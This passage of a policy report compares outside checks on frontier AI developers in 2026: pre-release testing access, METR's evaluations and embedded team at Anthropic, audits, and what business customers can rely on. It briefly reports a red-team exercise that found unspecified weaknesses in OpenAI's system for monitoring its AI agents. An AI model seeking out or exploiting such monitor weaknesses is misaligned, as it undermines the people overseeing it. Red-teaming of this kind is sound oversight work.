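The second exception could matter in practice, because few organisations have the necessary skills and developers release models every few weeks. The appendix also lets the developer choose the evaluator and gives the evaluator no right to publish. Any report from the evaluator goes into the confidential Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Because the appendix requires tests of the model, a document review such as METR's work on Opus 4.6 would not be enough by itself.

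### Who got access in 2026

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. But in September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

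Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report.

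The request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but even a few weeks can deprive the institute of its chance to find a fault before the public starts using the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Mythos 5.1, includes results from the institute, so the institute could still test at least one new model despite the policy.

Mythos 5.1 got some outside scrutiny before release. METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, using scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It wrote the first draft of the summary in the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment was preliminary and covered one kind of ability, and much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

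### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators with continuing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

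The METR team has six members, who use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

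These terms are much better for the public than February's. They are also narrower than the terms of METR's November assessment, which began in August and let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some AI company employees.

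Anthropic could end METR's access, so METR lacks the authority of a bank examiner, whom the bank can't dismiss. METR still provides some check, since it has twice published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. It also depends less on developers' money than a paid auditor would. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Hungary has proposed a version backed by public authority, in which EU safety teams would work inside the leading developers. A team on site might notice a problem that the AI Office would not have known to ask about. Martino Lena, who mentions the proposal, considers access necessary but warns that more experts would still be judging companies by the companies' own standards.

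All these arrangements depend on employees who are willing to talk. Cautious employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will say very little, and the evaluator may never learn which records to request. Clear written permission would protect both the employee and the company's secrets. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

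### Four kinds of check compared

| | Evaluation | Document review | Audit | Embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 | METR's team at Anthropic |
| Access | The model, often for days or weeks | The unredacted report and answers to questions | All materials reasonably necessary | Internal tools, records and staff |
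| Independence | Developer chose the evaluator and could edit the summary | Developer could veto publication | No financial interests in each other; fee can't depend on the result | No veto, but the developer can end access |
| Cost | Ten business days of model access | Two weeks to a first draft | A new audit every year | Six people on a continuing basis |
| What the public learns | Selected test results | A verdict, objections and the importance of redactions | Whether the developer complied, in a summary and a redacted report | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with limited redactions |

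Each method misses things that another could find. A document reviewer can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results, but someone has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they work. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several previously unknown weaknesses. A review of OpenAI's description of the system might have missed all of them.

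Wider access also creates a security risk, because every outside body that holds a developer's files is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

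### Can business customers rely on these checks?

A business customer can use a published review as background on the developer but not as proof that its own product works. METR's reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophic risks, so the European lender couldn't use them to find out how often a model misreads a payslip. The reviews also go out of date quickly. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 covered that model and others within a stated scope, so a bank that has switched to Opus 5.5 would have to check whether the reasoning still applies. The bank would probably have no claim against METR if the verdict was wrong, because it has no contract with METR.

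The Illinois audits may be somewhat more useful to a bank's risk team because they will happen every year, but a developer could pass one with a model that performs badly at lending. The security audits that developers already offer, such as SOC 2 reports, are the only checks described here that auditors prepare for business customers, and they cover the company's controls.

A lender that needs independent evidence about its own tool can hire an evaluator to test the finished product, with the developer's written permission for any attacks on the product's safeguards. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests are especially valuable to a lender because it can run them again when the developer updates the model.

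The lender could also ask the developer to put a narrow question to an evaluator that has already seen the confidential file. The question might be whether the unpublished results on prompt injection contradict the public card. The evaluator could answer yes or no without revealing an attack, and the lender could show the answer to its supervisor. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published terms promise this service, so the lender would have to negotiate for it.
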